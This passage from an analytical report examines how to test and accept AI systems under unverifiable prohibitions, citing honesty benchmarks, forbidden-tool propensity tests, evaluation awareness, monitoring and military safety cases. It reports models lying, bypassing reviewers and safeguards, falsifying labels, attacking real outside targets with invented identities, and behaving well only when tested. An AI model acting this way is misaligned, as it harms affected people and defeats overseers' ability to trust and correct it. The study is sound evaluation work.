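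Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. In the ten results they highlight, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 27 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were much more accurate but somewhat less honest. Part of the difference in honesty may come from the scoring, because small models more often give inconsistent answers to neutral questions, and the test counts a response as a lie only if it has recorded a belief for the model.

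Newer models do far better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty scores on MASK of 95.4 percent for that model, 90.3 percent for Opus 4.6 and 89.1 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The improvement isn't secure, though. Anthropic's September report describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It was more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false if it judged that they would do little harm.

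A model that writes a misleading press statement at a user's request doesn't deceive the user, but it might deceive the public. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes such cases. They build the intent to mislead into each example and don't check separately whether the model has it. An armed force would want a different rule, because misleading an enemy is a normal part of war and an officer might legitimately ask for a cover story. Requirement C avoids some of this problem by naming the person the assistant must not mislead.

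The measurements also contain errors, which matter more as models lie less often. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86 percent of the time. That level of agreement is enough to distinguish a model that lies in 63 percent of examples from one that lies in 27 percent. But for a model that lies in fewer than 5 percent, the grader's mistakes could outnumber the lies, unless newer graders are much better.

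### Checking the record instead

MASK would miss an assistant that truthfully says it found no report but doesn't mention that it searched only a small part of the library. This omission is misleading and may violate requirement C, but Ren and colleagues deliberately exclude omissions.

The agency has one advantage in that requirement C covers only what the assistant did, which a log can record. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows why the record matters. Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on a set of programming tasks, and the few solutions that an automated grader flagged looked like false positives. The model's account of its work was convincing, but comparing it with the code showed that the model had claimed to use different numbers from the ones in the code, and the differences affected what the code did.

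Digital Applied (2026) cites a larger comparison of this kind from Anthropic's June report. Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6 percent of the time, against 65.2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. Yet Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1 percent for honesty on MASK. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but an agency that relied on the MASK result would have badly misjudged how far to trust the model's reports on its own work.

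The agency could therefore replace much of requirement C with a narrower rule that the assistant shall not give a false account of its search. It could also require every answer to state how many reports the assistant searched, and have a program insert the number from the log. Neither rule depends on what the model believes, and a false account misleads an analyst whether or not the model intended it to.

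However, ignoring a model's beliefs discards useful information. A model that makes honest mistakes will probably make them at a similar rate on similar questions, while a deceptive model might behave well wherever someone checks the log and badly elsewhere, so the agency would like to know which it has. Researchers are beginning to look for evidence inside models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a method in which an investigator examines a model's internal activity and a judge model scores whether a particular state, such as treating the situation as a test, affected a choice. This may eventually make internal states easier to observe, but the judge's scores also need checking.

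### Positive wording and tolerable rates

People want AI models to do some things, such as report their uncertainty and accept shutdown, as well as to avoid others. These positive requirements are also meant to hold every time, so a single refusal to shut down would violate one just as a single lie would violate a ban on lying. But they are easier to test, because testers can create the situations where they apply. Testers can order a shutdown 3,000 times and record what happens. To test for deception, they have to invent a temptation and hope that it resembles the ones the system will meet.

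Reporting uncertainty can even become an ordinary capability requirement. Kalai and colleagues suggest setting several confidence thresholds and comparing how often the model answers correctly and incorrectly at each. At a threshold of 90 percent, for example, at least 90 percent of the answers it gives should be right. One overconfident answer wouldn't violate this requirement, and a few hundred questions would give a useful estimate of how often the model's answers are right.

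A stronger objection is that the bans don't need to be absolute. A disposition is a tendency, and people call a colleague honest despite a few lies in 20 years. If the agency restates each ban as a rate, such as no more than one false citation in 1,000 answers, it can test the ban with about 3,000 trials without a violation. The objection is a good one for fabrication, because the agency can draw its test questions from those its analysts ask in their work.

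It works less well for deception. The MASK examples are designed to provoke lies, so a model that lies in 4 percent of them may lie far less often in normal use. It may also lie more often under some pressure the examples don't include. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young add that, for a property like safety, a few departures from good behavior may change the overall verdict. For example, an invented coordinate in a list of targets may be unacceptable even if it happens only once a month, a rate that is tolerable for flattering remarks.

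No set of trials can confirm any of these six bans as an absolute, so that part of the original claim stands. The same is true of "the weapon shall not fire without a command", and engineers have found ways to work with that. For fabrication, and for exceeding authority where someone has written clear permissions, coverage is nearly the only obstacle, so the agency can measure violations and block many of them with a program. Deception, deliberate underperformance and flattery are harder because testers often can't tell whether a given answer is a violation. If the agency ran 3 million trials of requirement C as it is now written, it could not reliably mark the answers.

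## What do tests of forbidden AI conduct show, if a model may know it is being tested?

Even when testers can reliably recognize a violation, they may wait a very long time to see one in ordinary use, so researchers run propensity tests. They give a model a task, a forbidden way to complete it and some pressure to complete it that way, then count how often the model breaks the rule. The count is most reliable when the violation is an action that a program can log, such as using a forbidden tool.

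### Offering a forbidden shortcut

Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, built 979 scenarios of this kind. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and "self-proliferation", in which an AI copies itself or gathers resources without permission. Each scenario works like this:

1. The model receives a role, a task and two tools that could each complete the task. Its instructions forbid one of the tools and describe the harm it would cause.
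2. Whenever the model uses the permitted tool, it gets an error message and learns that the fault isn't its own. Only the forbidden tool will finish the job.
3. The model can keep trying or give up. Either way, it eventually receives a message that increases the pressure. There are up to 12 of these messages, from increasingly senior people.
4. If the model uses the forbidden tool at any point, the scenario counts as a violation.

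The tools are simulated, so nobody is harmed. Each scenario runs with six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline, a financial loss or a threat to replace the model, for a total of 5,874 tasks. The table shows how often some of the 12 models used the forbidden tool.

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, tool has a harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
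| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked equally safe when tested without pressure, but under pressure Gemini 2.0 Flash broke the rule more than six times as often as Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer who tested them only without pressure would have missed this difference.

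Renaming the forbidden tool also made a large difference, although the instructions still banned it and described the same harm. Some of these models seem to avoid tools that sound harmful more reliably than tools their instructions forbid. Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the violations, because the models answered "no" over 99 percent of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether they could use the forbidden tool.

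These rates don't predict how often a model would break rules in ordinary work, where the permitted method usually succeeds. The test also gives a model 13 rounds in which to break the rule. A model with a 5 percent chance of breaking it in each round would do so in 49 percent of scenarios. Repetition explains the rates only in part, because models that broke the rule did so after two or three pressure messages on average.

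Sehwag and colleagues also found a correlation of only about 0.10 between violation rates and a popular ranking of general ability. They conclude that a model's tendency to break rules is largely unrelated to its capability. This is plausible, but with 12 models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6. The result is still a good reason not to treat a high capability score as evidence that a model will follow rules.

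### Tests of newer models

All of those models date from 2025 or earlier. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on several newer tests. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception and sabotage, contributed the last test in the table.

| Situation | Violation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated reviewer has refused an action | Retries it or bypasses the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
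| A warning or access restriction blocks the task | Looks for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has a planted shortcut outside its scope | Attacks the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Causes a forbidden outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Follows them | 52% | 0% |
| A simulated research task involves labeling data | Falsifies labels | 36% | 0.17% |

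Astra did much better on every test. OpenAI built the first two after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have learned the right responses from them. In a separate test, OpenAI gave the models a task that needed a search tool but made the tool unavailable. Sol's answers omitted this fact ten times as often as Astra's.

The zeros come from narrow situations. The planted shortcut, for example, involved two pieces of infrastructure in unusually difficult hacking tasks. Apollo's test had many runs, but all on a single task. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of another 20,000 in which the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. At the original rate, it would have falsified labels in about 34 of those 20,000 runs, so the explanation clearly helped. But the clean runs are weak evidence of whether Astra would falsify anything else.

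AISI, the UK's AI testing institute, got a much less favorable result. It put Astra in simulated hacking exercises that seemed to offer internet access by accident, and watched for attacks on outside software projects. Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs when the rules excluded it more explicitly. The second result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.3 percent. AISI reported in a September blog post that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

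Astra did far better than its predecessor at staying within the scope of a hacking task in OpenAI's planted-shortcut test, but worse than earlier models in AISI's test. Both results may be correct, because the situations differ, but a buyer who saw only one of them would get the wrong impression. AISI's figures also suggest that buyers should write their prohibitions down, since one clearer rule cut violations by a factor of about 30.

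These tests can stop a release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

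Giving up a planned release is expensive, so this is good evidence that the tests matter to OpenAI. The company evidently doesn't require zero violations, though, since it released GPT-6 Astra with the rates in the table. It enforces a limit on how much misconduct is tolerable, and it both sets that limit and judges whether a model meets it.

### Two explanations for a clean record

A test that finds no violations is harder to interpret than one that does, because a model may behave well only when it notices signs of a test. Evaluation awareness, which is common in current models, is the ability to notice such signs, together with any resulting change in conduct. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41 percent of samples, and in 51 percent at the highest reasoning setting. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 28 percent. Apollo had only three days for its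 tests and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction.

Apollo may be slightly too cautious about the improvement over Sol. Even if Astra suspected a test in half of the 10,000 labeling runs and behaved well in those runs only for that reason, the other 5,000 would contain at most 17 violations, or 0.34 percent, compared with Sol's 36 percent. Awareness could explain the whole improvement only if Astra often suspected a test without mentioning it, which nobody can rule out from the written reasoning alone.

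Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the general problem as a theorem. Suppose one assistant never gives analysts a false account of its search, while another gives false accounts in 5 percent of its ordinary work but never when it detects signs of a test. If every trial contains such signs, both assistants pass every trial. The theorem makes three assumptions:

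- Testers observe the model's conduct in a finite set of situations.
- The model may be of a kind whose conduct depends on signs of testing.
- At least two possible models behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

Each possible test result then has the same probability under both models, so no method of analyzing the results can distinguish them.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the third assumption. For any finite test, we can imagine two models that behave the same on the test and differently elsewhere. This problem predates concerns about evaluation awareness, and testers normally deal with it by drawing trials at random from real use. Evaluation awareness undermines this remedy because a trial is still a test, however closely its questions match real ones, and the model may know that.

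Let p(test) be the violation rate during tests and p(use) the rate in service. The zero-failure bound limits p(test), and testers apply the same limit to p(use) because they assume that measuring a system doesn't change how it behaves. If the model can tell testing from service, they can't rely on that assumption, and no number of clean trials limits p(use).

Bayesian statistics has the same limitation. Suppose an agency starts out 90 percent confident that its assistant always complies. It assigns a 5 percent chance that the assistant complies only when tested, and a 5 percent chance that it breaks the rule once in 100 answers, whether or not it is being tested. After 299 clean trials, the agency can nearly rule out the last possibility, and its confidence that the assistant always complies rises to 94.5 percent. Further trials can never raise it above 94.7 percent, because an assistant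 that complies only when tested is just as likely to produce clean results as one that always complies.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with two simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the test version, the bridge is always surrounded by visible guardrails. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the careful agent failed nine times and the other eight. When guardrails were present only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.02 percent of episodes and the other in 48 percent.

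Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one harmless response when its instructions indicated an evaluation and another when they indicated ordinary use. It did this perfectly on new prompts, but mostly failed when the instructions were reworded. The experiment shows that a real language model can behave differently when its instructions indicate an evaluation, but not that models develop this behavior without deliberate training, or that it would be stable if they did.

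A test can still find violations and measure conduct under the conditions it covers. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that testing is useless or that well-behaved models are secretly deceptive. The theorem also applies to models with no strategy. A model might have learned habits from test-like text that don't carry over to other text, as the guardrails example suggests.

A further result describes how much the signs of testing would have to shrink:

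V ≤ √(2I).

Here V is the most that the probability of any kind of action can differ between tests and real use, and I measures how much the model can learn from its observations about which setting it is in. If tests and real use are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when they look identical, to about 0.69, when the model can always tell them apart. If I is 0, the model's conduct can't differ between them, which is encouraging for efforts to make tests more realistic.

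A very low violation rate is much harder to establish. To guarantee that V is no more than 1 in 1,000, testers would need to reduce I to 0.0000005, less than a millionth of its maximum. It is hard to see how they could confirm that so little information was getting through. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which an AI agent in a sealed test environment identified the organization by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

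### Playing up to the researchers

Suspicion of a test could also make a model behave worse. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that some models misbehave because they detect that AI researchers are looking for misbehavior and give the researchers what they seem to want. If so, tests would overstate how often these models break rules in ordinary use.

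In some well-known experiments, models behaved better when they had reason to think that someone was monitoring them. A common interpretation is that the models were scheming, or hiding goals of their own from people who might change them. The researchers argue that scheming alone doesn't easily explain why models misbehave when told they are in real use, because a schemer that suspects a test should behave well whatever it is told. When Baek and colleagues told models that they were serving real users, the models still classified 15 to 55 percent of conversations as tests. The share rose in every model when the text resembled an AI researcher's writing.

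This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. Asking a model whether it is in a test may make a test seem more likely. Baek and colleagues also acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might not act on every suspicion, for example if it considered the signs unreliable. In another experiment, they trained models to be more flattering and found that the models became more sensitive to signs of evaluation. This supports a connection between flattery and sensitivity to evaluation, but it doesn't establish which one caused the misconduct in earlier tests.

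In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly recognizes as fake, the 60 attacks in 499 runs are weak evidence about what it would do to real ones. AISI has said it is still studying this.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July, using several models and deliberately giving them access to the real internet. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in about a fifth of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer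 refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real. If Mythos 5 thought it was in a fictional exercise, its conduct doesn't show that it would knowingly deceive real people, but the maintainer it tried to deceive was real. A prohibition on attacking outsiders applies whether or not the model knows its actions are real. The possibility of mistaking real activity for an exercise should especially worry a military user, because its people move between exercises and operations that are supposed to resemble each other.

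The incident was not typical. AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, hadn't told the agents to avoid real people, and had misconfigured some runs so that the task seemed impossible to finish within its scope. But the agents also behaved this way in other runs, where they could have finished the task legitimately. AISI was measuring hacking ability, and found the violations only because its security staff noticed unusual network traffic. It is now searching past tests for similar conduct it may have missed.

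Some tests avoid these complications by describing a situation and asking the model what it would do. They are cheap, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are poor evidence of how agents, or models that can act using tools, would behave. In their example, a company plans to replace a model. A questionnaire might explain the plan in three paragraphs and ask whether the model would secretly copy itself. A working agent would receive a stream of lunch plans, company emails and technical files, with the replacement mentioned somewhere in the middle. It would have to notice the plan, see why it mattered and choose among thousands of possible actions.

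Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the question is still open and their evidence is preliminary. *PropensityBench* supports them. The models it tested almost always answered that the forbidden tool was off limits, then used it in 10.5 to 79 percent of scenarios under pressure. Knowing a rule is not quite the same as predicting that one will follow it, but anyone who relied on the models' answers would have badly underestimated the violations.

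### Replaying real work

One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, so neither Astra nor Sol could damage anything. A monitor graded each result for misconduct on a scale from 0 to 4.

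Grade 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at this level or above, and Sol received 73. If the models were equally prone to misconduct, a difference this large would occur less than once in 1,000 such comparisons. In one case, a user asked Astra to deploy an urgent change from unreviewed code, and Astra altered a safeguard that would have prevented the deployment.

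The replayed tasks seem to have aroused less suspicion than Apollo's scenarios. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of them, compared with at least 41 percent in Apollo's tests, but this was still well above the 0.76 percent in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion, Astra's advantage at grade 3 stayed about the same, going from 53 to 57 percent fewer flags. OpenAI also asked a judge model to pick the real work from pairs of real and simulated work. The judge picked Astra's simulated version 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

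Of the available remedies, this one has the best evidence. It also suits the intelligence agency, which could replay thousands of analysts' past questions, each with the library as it stood that day, and compare a new model's answers with the old ones before anyone relied on the new model.

Replaying past work, however, tests only the last step of each task, so it would miss misconduct that develops over several steps. People may also use a better model for new kinds of work, which past tasks would not cover. OpenAI's employees are not typical users, and the company treats the results mainly as a guide to risk inside its own offices. Astra's rate of 34 in 54,218 is about one in 1,600, or about 63 cases a day for an organization that runs 100,000 similar tasks daily. Confirming a much lower rate would take far more past tasks than most organizations have.

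### Watching a system in service

Monitoring after release largely avoids the gap between test and use, because every observation comes from real use. A month of checking real answers for false citations would give the agency 3 million trials without anyone writing test questions. Continuous monitoring also reduces the problem of a model that behaves well only when it detects monitoring.

OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, both inside and outside the company. An agency that ran a model on its own closed network would have to do its own monitoring, since the vendor couldn't see what the model was doing. It would also need a monitor that recognized the violations it cared about. OpenAI found that highly destructive behavior is usually obvious from the model's actions alone. But a monitor may need the model's written reasoning to distinguish deliberate underperformance from an honest mistake.

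Such reasoning is becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessors' to contain evidence of misconduct, and that Astra can do more without writing any reasoning. If this trend continues, OpenAI expects to be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehavior. It therefore treats monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on training the model to behave well.

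Monitoring also finds a violation only after it has begun. In July, AISI stopped every run within an hour of the security alert, but the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. AISI is now introducing monitoring built for that exercise, which might have caught them sooner. Even an hour would be too long for conduct that does immediate damage, such as sending a file to the wrong person.

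### Reading internal states

Two models that give the same answers in every test might still differ in how they produce them. A model that complies only when tested has to represent the signs of a test internally and use them, while a model that always complies doesn't have to. Santos-Grueiro argues that evidence from inside the models could therefore distinguish them, but does not claim that current methods are good enough to do so.

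Baek and colleagues tried a version of this on a model with about 20 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many with a recognizable meaning. They chose some features related to pleasing an audience, such as concern about ratings, and others related to scheming, such as concern about being caught. They then compared 200 responses written under apparent monitoring with 200 written without it.

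Features about ratings were 75 percent more active under monitoring, while features about detection were only 7 percent more active. This fits the idea that the model was trying to please. But the detection features were the most active of all in both conditions, perhaps because both sets of prompts discussed monitoring. Baek and colleagues then altered the features directly and concluded that current methods can't distinguish flattery from scheming in these tests.

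Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young likewise judge that researchers don't yet understand how models work internally well enough to evaluate safety rigorously, and say that practically all useful assessments still rely on behavior. Internal evidence may be more useful for the narrower question of whether a model's conduct changes when testers suppress its internal signs of suspecting a test. Testers can ask this without knowing the model's motives. If violations increased, the model's clean record would be suspect. If nothing changed, the agency would have somewhat better grounds for trusting the record, provided that the testers had found all the relevant signs.

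## How can a system be accepted when its prohibitions cannot be fully verified?

The official who decides whether analysts may use the assistant will have a clean test record of uncertain value, a program that blocks some violations, and no proof that the assistant never misleads anyone. Engineers who face such decisions often write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

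### Building an assurance case

The British, who developed the idea of arguing explicitly that a system is safe, usually call such an argument a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the idea to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. These led to recommendations that operators make such an argument for their systems. British defense standards later required a similar argument for military equipment.

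Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, adapt the method to military AI. They work for the Defense Department, Johns Hopkins and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Every case in their framework has the same top claim, that within its defined scope the system will do what its owners intend without introducing "unacceptable risks" at any stage of its life. This claim is much weaker than a prohibition, because it covers only that scope and allows some risk. The framework doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each program has to choose its own.

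Engineers divide the top claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. For a drone that must stay inside a fence, part of the case might look like this:

- Claim: the drone will not cross the fence in winds up to a stated speed.
- Sub-claim: the monitor takes over at least 60 meters from the fence. Evidence: a proof about its code.
- Sub-claim: the drone can always brake within 60 meters. Evidence: flight tests at full load.
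- Recorded doubt: an enemy could jam the navigation signal, so that the monitor has the wrong position.

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense calls doubts about an assurance case "defeaters" and wants each one documented with a counterargument or a remedy. It also recommends writing the case while engineers are still building the system, so that they can improve the design where the argument is weak.

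The guidebook warns that these cases take a lot of work, become complicated, and make overall confidence hard to calculate. If a claim needs five independent sub-claims and each is 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77 percent. With 20 sub-claims, it is 36 percent.

### The Nimrod

An assurance case can also make people more confident in a false claim. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of 1960s design, caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, contractors had completed a safety case in which they judged the aircraft safe.

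The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), was scathing about this safety case. The case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, looked back on it in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). The Nimrod's original manufacturers wrote the case without involving the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, few of whom knew the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although it had not properly dealt with 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one.

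The review attributed much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. This argument from a clean record was poor because the aircraft was aging and in heavier use, so past flights did not fairly test its current condition. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which should have been a warning.

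Haddon-Cave's more general criticism is that safety cases tend to become "self-fulfilling prophesies". If a customer pays a team to argue that a system is safe, the team will look for evidence that it is. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable but wants them renamed "Risk Cases", kept short, and written by the services with a major role for operators. The claim should be that "the risks are controlled", not that the system is safe.

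American practice may already be closer to this. Squair (2013), in *Measurement + Control*, recalls that in the few US contractors' reports Squair had reviewed, the contractors claimed only that they had eliminated or controlled the hazards they identified. Squair finds this wording wise and realistic. It is more honest, but it leaves out the hazards nobody identified, which might be most of the hazards for a ban on misleading people.

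The usual reply to the charge of bias is to record defeaters, which makes authors look for reasons they might be wrong. The Nimrod shows that this isn't enough, since the fatal risk was among those its safety case had identified but left unresolved. Before the system enters service, someone should have to resolve each recorded doubt or sign for it by name. It also helps if someone other than the author looks for the doubts.

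Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern but think it matters more whether other approaches do better. That is hard to answer. Sujan (2016) mentions studies that found a lack of evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool. But the obvious alternative, a checklist, is at least as easy to complete without thinking, and a large part of the problem with the Nimrod safety case was that people treated it as a checklist.

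### Safety cases for frontier AI

Researchers have recently begun to write safety cases for the most capable AI models. In *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four kinds of argument: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

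The first kind is the most developed. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) published a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help to hackers. Developers list the ways the model could cause harm, choose test tasks that represent them, and try hard to get the model to succeed. If the model still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability.

This is an argument from absence of evidence. Such arguments can be sound, as a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list explains in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Someone can show that there are no Ferraris in a bedroom by looking in every space big enough to hold one, in a way that would reveal one if it were there.

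The strength of the argument depends on how good the search was. Let q be the probability, before the search, that a fault exists, and d the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the fault exists is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q).

Suppose the probability q that an object is present is 50 percent. If a search has a 95 percent chance of detecting the object when it is present (d = 0.95) and finds nothing, q falls to about 5 percent. If d is only 0.2, q falls to 44 percent. In a search for a Ferrari, d is close to 1 because a Ferrari is hard to miss.

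d can be reasonably high for an argument from inability, because testers can give the model good tools and many attempts. But the conclusion applies only to the model tested. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into AISI's hardest network, but its successor did so every time. A ban on deception needs the third kind of argument, that the model is trustworthy, and d is much harder to estimate for that kind. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, d could be close to zero no matter how many tests it passes.

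Researchers can estimate d by planting a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. A military buyer that rents a model from a vendor usually has the same limited access. Even a good result would show only that the search finds planted faults, which may be easier to find than natural ones.

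Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 combines several arguments. It cites a lack of evidence that the model had consistent dangerous goals, and argues that the model wasn't capable enough to carry out complex sabotage without being caught. It concludes that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. With the second argument, the case depends less on the model's good behavior in tests, but that argument will weaken as models improve.

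### Who signs for the remaining risk

An assurance case informs a decision, but someone still has to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) specifies who may accept it for safety and environmental hazards, using the risk levels from MIL-STD-882E, the general safety standard. That person must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard.

| Risk level | Example | Who accepts it | Must the users' representative agree? |
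|---|---|---|---|
| High | A death, "occasional" | The service's or department's top acquisition official | Yes |
| Serious | A death, "remote" | Program executive officer, who oversees several programs | Yes |
| Medium | A death, "improbable" | Program manager | No |
| Low | A minor injury with no lost workday, "remote" | Program manager | No |

The users' representative comes from the command whose people or equipment are at risk and must be equivalent in rank to the person who signs. Users lose this protection if engineers judge a fatal accident "improbable" instead of "remote", because the program manager can then accept the risk without the users' agreement. Program managers also have schedules to meet. According to Air University, Hegseth ordered monthly reports on how fast the Pentagon's leading AI projects deploy, which will become benchmarks for other programs.

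The Department of Defense requires programs to record each hazard, the accidents it could cause, the estimated risk, the remedies chosen and the evidence that they work. Programs must also keep, for the life of the system, the documents that supported each risk acceptance. If an accident or a user's report shows that the risk is higher than estimated, someone has to accept it again. According to a briefing from NDIA, a defense industry association, an acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment. By that rule, the risk would have to be accepted again for each new version of a language model.

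When nobody can state a probability, as with software, the required level of rigor determines who signs to accept the risk. Whitford's tutorial shows that a program that leaves out required work records the risk as high, serious, medium or low, depending on how critical the software is. The official therefore accepts a risk based on missing evidence rather than on an estimated accident rate. Local rules can be stricter. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement for one test complex, treats serious software risks as high.

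This approach would suit an unverified prohibition well, but a false citation that hurts nobody would probably rate as negligible on the standard's severity scale, so a program manager alone could accept the risk. Kapusta and colleagues define harm more broadly to include damage to "mission outcomes". The agency could adopt their definition and require a senior official, with the agreement of the head of the analysts, to sign for any prohibition it hasn't verified.

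### Limit, check, watch or refuse

The official could accept the system for limited uses. For example, the agency could allow the assistant for background research but not for choosing targets, where an invented coordinate might kill someone. People tend to extend a useful tool to new tasks, so keeping the assistant off the targeting network would be safer than relying on a written rule.

The official could also require a human check. Given how the Patriot crews came to trust their automation, the check should be a specific task, such as opening every cited report before it goes into a briefing, rather than a general instruction to be careful.

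A third option is to monitor the system in service and withdraw it if violations exceed a set number. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect in September, calls for automated monitoring of software and directs operational testers to accept sufficiently realistic field data as test evidence. Kapusta and colleagues make assurance depend on continued monitoring, with reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear. The official should set the number before the system enters service, because once people depend on a tool, they get used to its faults, as the RAF did with the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

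The official can also refuse to accept the system, which is most reasonable when a violation would be severe, nobody could detect it in time, and the older method is adequate.

Refusing or delaying a system can also do harm. In its January strategy, the Pentagon argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Delay can certainly lead to deaths. The F-16's collision avoidance system saved at least ten pilots in its first several years, so fielding it a year later would probably have meant about one more death. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the new policy measures success by how quickly the department adopts technology rather than by how reliable that technology is.

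Neither side can be right about every system, because the answer depends on how many lives more testing would save and how many would be lost during the delay. Suppose a system would save ten lives a year but its faults would kill two people a year, and six more months of testing would halve the deaths from faults. The delay would lead to a net loss of four lives. If the system is due to be replaced in ten years, the testing would save 9.5 lives over the nine and a half years of service left after the delay, so the military should test first. If the replacement is due in one year, the testing would save only half a life, so the military should field the system now.

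This partly supports the Pentagon's view, since vendors replace AI models so often that long tests of each one may not be worthwhile. But it is also a reason to spend time on checkers, logs and audits, which an agency can keep using when the model changes. A limited release can provide much of the benefit while testing continues.

### Requirement B, rewritten

The agency could replace requirement B, the ban on citing reports that don't exist, with a version in three parts that it can check:

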